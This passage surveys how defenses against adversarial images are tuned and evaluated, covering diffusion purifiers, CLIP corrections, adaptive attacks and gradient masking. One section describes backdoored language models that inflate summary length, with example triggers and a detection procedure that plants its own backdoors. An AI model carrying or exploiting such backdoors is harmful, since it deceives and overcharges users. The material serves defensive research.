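Another approach is to make the exact setting matter less. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, describe t* as hard to tune and draw noise levels at random from a range. Their defense adjusts the received image by gradient descent. Each iteration draws a new noise level, adds that much noise to the current image, denoises it in one step, and updates the current image to reduce its difference from the denoised version.

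With this objective alone, both clean and robust accuracy eventually fell significantly as the number of iterations grew, because the image drifted towards a typical picture and lost its own content. Zhang and colleagues then added a term that keeps the denoised current image close to the denoised received image. Both accuracies then levelled off, with robust accuracy staying near its peak, so a poor guess at the number of iterations lowers accuracy only slightly. The designer still has to choose the range of noise levels. Zhang and colleagues used only low levels because heavy noise destroys detail.

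### More noise for less typical images

Sun and colleagues found that different images need different timesteps, and their method tries to predict the right one for each image. It uses the *score*, the direction in which an image would change to become more probable under a diffusion model. The length of the score tends to be small for clean images and large for unusual ones. In a batch of CIFAR-10 images, the length increased as the attack budget rose from 0 to 8/255.

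The method averages the score over several noise levels and takes the length N(x) of the result. One version of the rule then sets the timestep to

t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + e^(−(N(x) − μ)/τ)),

where μ is the average of N over 5,000 clean images. With t* = 100 and b = 0, an image with an average clean score gets 50 steps, and a very unusual image gets almost 100. A positive b lets the most unusual images exceed 100 steps.

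This rule takes only its reference point μ from the clean images. The value t* = 100 comes from DiffPure. Sun and colleagues set τ, which controls how sharply the timestep responds to the score, to 20 because that value gave the highest robust accuracy against PGD at 8/255.

They added the rule to three diffusion purifiers and computed the attacks through the whole defense. The table includes GDMP, a purifier that keeps the result close to the received image while denoising.

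| Purifier, dataset and L∞ budget | Clean accuracy, fixed → per image | Robust accuracy, fixed → per image |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 89.71% → 93.29% | 47.98% → 48.63% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.45% → 94.08% | 36.72% → 40.95% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, 4/255 | 68.23% → 70.25% | 30.34% → 33.66% |

For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, the gain in robust accuracy is about three of the 512 test images, which is similar to the variation between runs. The gain in clean accuracy is much clearer, and seems to come mainly from giving clean images less noise. A single constant can't do that without also weakening the defense against attacks. These tests use one L∞ budget per dataset, so they don't show whether the rule adjusts well when the budget changes. The rule added about half a second per image on CIFAR-10 and raised the total time per image on ImageNet from 9.0 to 14.4 seconds.

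### ReACT-CLIP: a strength for each budget and image

Malik and colleagues directly tested changes in the budget. Their defense corrects CLIP's embedding of an image. It adds Gaussian noise of scale σ to ten copies of the image, averages their embeddings into an anchor, and moves the original embedding towards and past the anchor. A larger σ generally gives a stronger correction.

Malik and colleagues swept σ over 12 datasets with the length of the move held fixed. Clean accuracy fell as σ grew, and the best σ grew with the budget, so no fixed σ suited all the budgets. A constant tuned on Gaussian noise would therefore have been a poor choice for at least some of them, whatever noise level the designer used.

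ReACT-CLIP chooses σ from the image's own response to noise. It adds weak noise (0.02) to one copy and stronger noise (0.05) to another, and measures how far each moves the embedding. Calling these distances d_low and d_high, the *relative drift* is

r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low.

Attacked images tend to have a larger r than clean ones, and r generally grows with the attack budget. The defense then sets

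σ = 0.03 + 0.042r.

An image whose embedding moves twice as far under the stronger noise has r = 1 and gets σ = 0.072. If it moves four times as far, r = 3 and σ = 0.156.

The two numbers in this rule come from known attacks:

1. Malik and colleagues attacked images from Caltech256, a set of object photographs, with ten steps of PGD at 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.
2. For each budget, they computed the average r and found the σ that gave the highest accuracy.
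3. They fitted a straight line to the four resulting pairs.

Four points are too few to establish the shape of the relationship, but a power law and a logistic curve fitted to the same points worked about as well.

A second rule determines whether to correct the image. It adds r to a measure of how much CLIP's class probabilities change when the image is mildly altered, and applies the correction if the sum is at least 0.7. The table compares the full defense's average results over the 12 datasets with those of two defenses that use a fixed σ of 0.1. AOM corrects every image, and the defense of Brahma and Biswas corrects only those with a large r.

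| PGD budget | CLIP alone | AOM | Brahma and Biswas | ReACT-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.52% | 50.60% | 62.70% | 65.38% |
| 1/255 | 3.40% | 55.86% | 47.42% | 58.47% |
| 4/255 | 0.07% | 49.62% | 46.85% | 61.04% |
| 8/255 | 0.03% | 30.83% | 28.14% | 59.92% |
| 16/255 | 0.02% | 13.33% | 10.64% | 59.83% |

ReACT-CLIP's accuracy stays near 60%, while that of the fixed defenses drops sharply. It is slightly lower at 1/255 because weakly attacked images look more like clean ones, and some go uncorrected. Among images that CLIP originally classified correctly, the second rule left 95.44% of clean ones alone and caught 93.24% of those attacked at 1/255.

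The choice of σ may not explain the whole advantage. The fixed defenses move the embedding 1.2 times the distance to the anchor, while ReACT-CLIP moves it 2.0 times. In a test meant to isolate the effect of σ, accuracy at 16/255 rose from 10.64% to 60.50%, but the test probably changed the length of the move too, because its figures for the fixed version are identical to those for Brahma and Biswas's defense. A fairer baseline would use the longer move and a fixed σ tuned to perform as well as possible across all budgets.

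The designer no longer has to know which budget an attacker will use, but the rule still depends on a known attack. By the strict definition, none of the attacks in the table is unseen, since PGD at all four budgets was used in setting σ. Caltech256 is also one of the 12 test datasets.

On nine datasets other than Caltech256, accuracy against AutoAttack ranged from 57.85% to 60.84% at the same four budgets. Accuracy against PGD also stayed stable at 24/255 and 32/255, beyond the range used to fit the line. These results are good signs that the rule extends to other images, algorithms and budgets, though neither attack resembles a patch or a blur.

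All of these attacks target CLIP without the defense. An attacker who doesn't know about the drift measurement has no reason to change how the embedding responds to noise, so the tests only measure how well r works as a signal when attackers aren't trying to manipulate it.

*FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar signal to control a counterattack. It measures how far the embedding moves under noise of up to 4/255 and up to 32/255, and divides the difference by the embedding's length. The further this value exceeds a threshold, the more the defense amplifies its starting noise, up to six times. Below the threshold, it usually shrinks the correction. Against AutoAttack at 1/255, the defense raised average accuracy over 16 datasets from 0.07% to 56.86%, and it lost about one point on clean images. The designer no longer sets the number of counterattack steps for each budget,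 but has to choose the threshold and the limits on amplification.

### Planting attacks to choose the settings

Defenses against *backdoors* offer a different way to tune without knowing the attack. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by tampering with a model's training data, and it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that make a language model write long summaries when the user asks for short ones, which raises the user's bill.

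Their defense searches for a phrase that lengthens the model's responses. To avoid finding ordinary requests for detail, such as "expanded", it penalizes phrases that change the model's internal activations in the same way as an open request for a long summary. The designer must choose the layer at which to measure the activations, the weight of the penalty, and the increase in length that counts as evidence of a backdoor.

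The designer has only the suspect model and a small set of clean examples, so the procedure, which they call "red-teaming", makes its own test cases:

1. Fine-tune five copies of the suspect model on clean examples.
2. Fine-tune five more copies with a planted backdoor, using the meaningless trigger "cf nb" in 2% of the examples that ask for a short summary.
3. Choose the layer where the planted trigger looks least like an open request for length.
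4. Run the search on all ten copies with different penalty weights. Keep the weight and threshold that recover the planted trigger most often and best separate the two groups of copies.
5. Apply the defense to the original model with these settings.

If the suspect model already has a backdoor, all ten copies probably inherit it, but the designer knows which five contain the planted one.

The settings worked on triggers that the designer had not planted, including "Tell me seriously" and "Briefly". Across four language models and two datasets, the defense detected at least eight in ten backdoored models and wrongly flagged 13 of 80 clean ones. Without the penalty, it flagged 66 clean ones. Choosing the settings took about 80% of the computation for finding a three-word trigger, because the search had to run on all ten copies.

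The planted backdoors resembled the real ones in most other respects. Both made summaries longer, and both came from altering 2% of the requests for short summaries. The results therefore show that the settings carry over to new triggers, but don't show whether they carry over to new kinds of backdoor.

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by most of the same researchers, introduced the procedure for text classifiers and includes a case where it failed. The attacker used "fabulous magnificent" as a trigger to make negative reviews count as positive. The defense detected none of the ten models with this backdoor, because its penalty pushes the search away from positive words. The trigger planted for tuning was meaningless, so tuning on it didn't reveal this problem. The selection regret may still have been small, since perhaps no penalty weight would have worked.

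The designer of a test-time defense could borrow the idea by attacking their own classifier and choosing the strength that works best. If the attack is PGD, this is ordinary tuning on a known attack, as in the calibration of ReACT-CLIP. The backdoor procedure is also useful because it tunes on the model the designer will use, so settings don't have to carry over from another model, and because it includes clean copies to measure false alarms. A designer could also draw the norm, budget and type of perturbation at random for each self-made attack, which would make the strength less specific to any one of them. This would take far more compute than tuning on noise, and the result would still depend on which attacks the designer thought to include.

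The timing of the attack limits how far this idea carries over to test-time defenses. The backdoor is already in the model when the designer starts tuning, and the attacker can't change it in response to the chosen penalty or threshold. With a test-time defense, the attacker makes the perturbation after the designer has fixed the strength.

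## Attackers who know the chosen setting

The noise used for tuning is drawn independently of the defense and stays the same whichever setting the designer chooses. An adaptive attacker, however, can study the finished defense, find what it leaves unchanged, and put the perturbation there.

Suppose a purifier keeps a CIFAR-10 image's components along k of its 3,072 directions and discards the rest, so a smaller k means a stronger defense. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all the directions, so noise of length 1.74 shrinks to 0.54 with k = 300 and to 0.31 with k = 100. A transfer attack that spreads its perturbation evenly shrinks in the same proportion. But an attacker who knows which directions the purifier keeps can put the whole perturbation in them, so the purifier removes none of it at either setting. The stronger setting may still leave that attacker with fewer harmful directions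 to choose from, but accuracy on noise doesn't measure this.

The attacker may know several settings at once. *ATAC* (2025) proposes a correction method for CLIP and tests it against attackers who know both the threshold that triggers the correction and the size of the correction step.

### Nine defenses, tested again

Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine test-time defenses with attacks adapted to each one. They found that none significantly improved on static defenses, which are classifiers that do no extra work at test time. These are six of their results on CIFAR-10, at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

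| Defense | Robust accuracy first reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Score-based purifier (Yoon and colleagues) | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| SODEF, which stabilises the classifier's features | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| SOAP | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Closest to SOAP in cost: a 40-step purifier using image augmentations | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |

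Four of the nine defenses made an already robust classifier less accurate under attack. The score-based purifier came closest to being an exception, raising an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 0% to 33.7%. But several adversarially trained classifiers in the same study reached 49% to 67% without a purifier.

The anti-adversary defense only makes the classifier more confident in its current label, so it almost never changes the label and can help only by disrupting attacks that use confidence scores. Under an attack that uses only the predicted label, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defense.

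AID-purifier shows how a transfer attack can lead a designer to choose the wrong setting. This defense alters an image until a second network classifies it as unattacked.

| Dataset | Classifier alone | With purifier, transfer attack | With purifier, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10.5% | 62.0% | 29.1% |

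If the purifier can only be on or off, turning it on gives better results in the transfer tests for all three datasets. Against the adaptive attack, leaving it off is better by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on CIFAR-100. On SVHN the purifier helps in both tests, though the classifier there was unusually weak to begin with.

Some transfer tests are weaker still because of a software default. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns it unchanged, so a transfer test from a robust classifier consists mostly of clean images. SODEF scored 60.9% in such a test, and 52.2% when Croce and colleagues also transferred the perturbations from failed attempts.

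### Choosing strength under an adaptive attack

The re-tests mostly used each defense's published settings. Lee and Kim varied the settings in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, but they first needed a better attack. DiffPure's designers had estimated gradients through the defense with a numerical solver, which gave a robust accuracy of 74.38% on CIFAR-10. When Lee and Kim computed gradients directly through a shortened version of the defense, accuracy fell to 46.84%.

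The quality of the attack also affects which setting looks best. In GDMP, "guidance" keeps the cleaned image close to the received one. Lee and Kim compared two kinds of guidance with no guidance.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Weaker adaptive attack | Stronger adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

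Under the weaker attack, the three options are within 1.6 points of each other. A designer who treated this as a tie and chose the option with the highest clean accuracy would pick structural similarity, which scores 31.6 points below the best option against the stronger attack. Guidance probably preserves the perturbation along with the image.

They also varied the number of noising steps, DiffPure's main strength setting, from 30 to 300. Clean accuracy fell as the number of steps increased, while robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then declined. In one comparison, robust accuracy was 44.77% at 100 steps, the setting Nie and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10, and 50.43% at 200 steps.

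That peak disappears when the classifier is already robust. With one adversarially trained classifier, accuracy was 69.03% with no purifier, 58.24% at 100 steps and 52.97% at 200. With another, it was 55.32%, 54.02% and 51.52%. Zero was the best of these three strengths for both classifiers. Tuning on noise could easily fail to reveal this, because a diffusion model is trained to remove Gaussian noise, so the purifier may well improve accuracy on noisy images whether or not it helps under attack.

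### The attacker has a setting too

A designer can run a diffusion purifier several times in a row, and an attacker can compute the perturbation through a different number of passes. Lee and Kim varied the two numbers separately and got these ImageNet results at 4/255.

| Passes in the defense | Attack computed through one pass | Attack computed through two passes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 19.84% | 26.84% |
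| Two | 27.85% | 25.00% |

An attacker who knows the defense picks the more damaging attack in each row, so the fair comparison is between 19.84% and 25.00%. By that measure, the second pass in the defense adds about 5 points, but it lowers clean accuracy from 64.80% to 59.06%. Comparing the rows under a fixed attack would give a different result. The second defense pass would seem to add 8 points if the attack always used one pass, and to lower accuracy by almost 2 points if it always used two.

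The same table allows a rough estimate of how much accuracy the designer gains by keeping the setting secret. Suppose the attacker has only these two attacks, and the designer picks the number of passes at random for each image. The designer does best by using one pass 29% of the time, which guarantees an average accuracy of 25.5% against either attack. Always using two passes guarantees 25.0%, even if the attacker knows the setting. Secrecy therefore adds half a percentage point here, which is less than the variation between runs.

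An attacker can sometimes do more damage by using a different setting from the defense's. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging attack used two passes against a three-pass defense and three passes against a five-pass defense.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked ImageNet images at 8/255 and found a much larger mismatch with JPEG compression. Compression discards fine detail, which may include the perturbation, and earlier work had claimed that repeating it strengthens the defense.

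| JPEG passes in the defense | Passes in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.50% |
| 10 | 10 | 58.94% |
| 50 | 50 | 67.92% |
| 50 | 10 | 58.76% |
| 50 | 5 | 43.56% |
| 50 | 1 | 7.10% |

The one-pass attack shows that going from 1 pass to 50 adds less than 2 points of accuracy, though a designer who always attacked through the exact defense would conclude that it adds 62. The extra passes mainly mask gradients, and an attacker can avoid this by computing the attack without them. A designer who measures Acc(θ; A(θ)) therefore needs to try attacks computed at other settings as well as at θ, and keep the lowest accuracy.

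This adds computation to an already demanding test. Lee and Kim estimate that a single experiment with 30 calls to the diffusion model would take almost ten days on one high-end graphics card. At that rate, a curve with ten settings would take over three months, even with one attack per setting. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) still lists memory limits and the instability caused by randomness as obstacles to testing such purifiers.

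### Compression that survives better

Not every setting that looks good under attack owes its success to masking. The main claim of Räber and colleagues is that compression becomes harder to attack when it produces realistic images. They tested CRDR, a learned compressor with a setting for realism, which controls how readily it fills in plausible detail. At 8/255 on ImageNet, the results were:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Attacker unaware of the defense | Strongest adaptive attack |
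|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, one pass | 70.30% | 60.76% | 0.24% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.14% | 8.60% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 57.36% | 21.18% |

Choosing among the three by clean accuracy or by accuracy under the unaware attack would select JPEG, which scores about 21 points below the best of the three against an adaptive attacker. But for the realism setting alone, high is better than low in all three columns.

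Räber and colleagues argue that masking doesn't explain the benefit of realism, partly because the loss surface that the attacker has to search gets no rougher as realism increases. Some masking remains, though. The strongest attack on the high-realism version used gradients from a less realistic version, which lowered accuracy to 21.18%, compared with 24.32% with gradients from the high-realism version itself. Longer attacks lowered accuracy further, but high realism still did better, with 6.46% accuracy after 400 steps compared with 1.52% for low realism.

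A longer attack can change how defenses rank. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) extended an adaptive attack on two purifiers for web-shop pages that AI agents act on. One lost 2.5 points of accuracy and the other lost 15. Both figures are rough because the test covered only 20 pages, but a 10-point gap between two candidates could close if the attacker continued for longer.

### The same defense with and without the attacker's knowledge

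Mirza and colleagues tested their energy-lowering defense, ET3, both ways. LLaVA, in the rows below, is a model that captions images and answers questions about them, using CLIP to process the images. Its scores average caption quality and answer accuracy over four datasets. All attacks have an L∞ budget of 4/255.

| System | No defense | ET3, unaware attacker | ET3, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
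| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | about 35% | 46.2% | 37.7% |
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 0.9 | 16.7 | 4.5 |
| LLaVA with CLIP adversarially trained at 2/255 | 18.3 | 30.9 | 25.5 |
| LLaVA with CLIP adversarially trained at 4/255 | 19.7 | 30.9 | 28.6 |

For the ResNet-50, the gain drops from 10.8 points against unaware attacks to 2.7 against adaptive ones. The adaptive test is demanding because an image counts as broken if either an attack through the defense or a transfer attack succeeds. The test used 1,000 images, so a gain of 2.7 points is about 27 images.

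The LLaVA results depend heavily on the image encoder. Against an adaptive attacker, ET3 keeps less than a quarter of its gain with ordinary CLIP and about four fifths with the more robustly trained version. ET3 helps ordinary CLIP the least in this setting but the most when the attacker is unaware of the defense, so a designer who relied on the unaware tests would be misled. Mirza and colleagues conclude that ET3 amplifies robustness the encoder already has, which fits both results.

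They tested ET3's strength setting less strictly, using only unaware attackers. Doubling the limit on how far ET3 may change an image gave further gains, especially against the largest attack budgets. Their results for classifying images directly with CLIP were also measured against unaware attackers, as were the ReACT-CLIP results of Malik and colleagues.

### Noise cannot reward gradient masking

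These failures suggest a reason to tune on noise. Making noisy images requires no gradients, so a setting can't score better on them merely by hiding gradients.

The argument is correct, though limited. A designer who tested JPEG by attacking through the exact defense would choose 50 passes for a benefit that is almost entirely false. On noise, 50 passes would score higher only if the classifier labelled more noisy photographs correctly. On clean photographs, 1 pass and 50 passes differ by less than two points, so a 62-point difference on noisy ones is very unlikely. The anti-adversary defense would gain nothing either, because it doesn't change labels and so all its settings would tie. The argument also fits Ford and colleagues' finding that several defeated defenses had failed to improve accuracy in noise.

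The protection depends on scoring the defense's settings by accuracy. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 on nine noisy images and 0.3 on a tenth. If a defense makes the classifier more confident, changing these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, no label changes, but the average cross-entropy loss falls from 0.44 to 0.33, so a designer who tuned on loss would turn the defense on.

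Choosing a setting by its noise score avoids rewarding gradient masking but doesn't detect it, because a setting can both remove noise well and mask gradients. If the designer then checks the frozen setting with a weak gradient-based attack, the defense will still look more robust than it is. One learned compressor tested by Räber and colleagues kept 78.84% accuracy at 4/255 against an attack that used its gradients. Replacing those gradients with random numbers made almost no difference, so the gradients contained no useful information. Another attack, which took its gradients from a substitute network, lowered accuracy to 0.98%.

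The argument also does not account for the direction of the perturbation. The purifier that keeps 300 directions masks nothing, yet testing it on noise still overstates how much of an adaptive perturbation it removes. Setting the strength on noise can also lead to too much or too little correction, for the reasons that apply to any attack.

Other tests avoid the same error while still searching for harmful directions. A transfer attack takes its gradients from the undefended classifier, so the defense can't obscure them. An attack that uses only predicted labels needs no gradients. Croce and colleagues allowed their label-only attack 10,000 queries per image. Testing with noise takes far less computation, but the label-only attack exposed weaknesses in the anti-adversary defense without any knowledge of the underlying model.

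### When an unaware attacker is a fair assumption

Some attackers may not know about the defense. For example, someone might compute perturbations once on a popular public model and post the images where many systems will process them. If each system prepares images in its own private way and gives the attacker no feedback, a transfer attack is a reasonable model of the threat. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) limits its claims to a case like this, with perturbations computed in advance on a separate model, and calls attackers who know the defense an open challenge.

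Under that assumption, a defense can be worth running even if it fails an adaptive test. On CIFAR-10, AID-purifier raises accuracy by 6.7 points against the transfer attack and lowers it by 5.5 against the adaptive one. It would raise average accuracy on attacked images as long as fewer than about 55% of attacks were adaptive.

This share can change. Once a defense blocks the easy attack, attackers have a reason to learn about the defense, and a setting fixed in advance won't adjust. The strength setting may be easy to learn, since there are often only a few plausible values and an attacker can try them all. If the designer publishes the noise procedure, someone with the same classifier, defense and similar images can repeat it and will probably get the same setting. The JPEG attacker didn't need the right number of passes, since modelling one was enough to defeat fifty.

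An attacker who studies the defense may also switch to a kind of perturbation it wasn't built for. *TARO* (2026) reports an attack on diffusion purifiers that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes. Two purifiers, one a version of DiffPure, had 0.0% robust accuracy against it on CIFAR-10. That figure isn't comparable with results at 8/255, because the attacker could change individual pixels by more.

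None of these studies measures how much real attackers know. A designer who assumes the attacker is unaware is relying on facts about the system, such as who can query it and whether its code is public. If those facts change, the designer has to check the assumption again.
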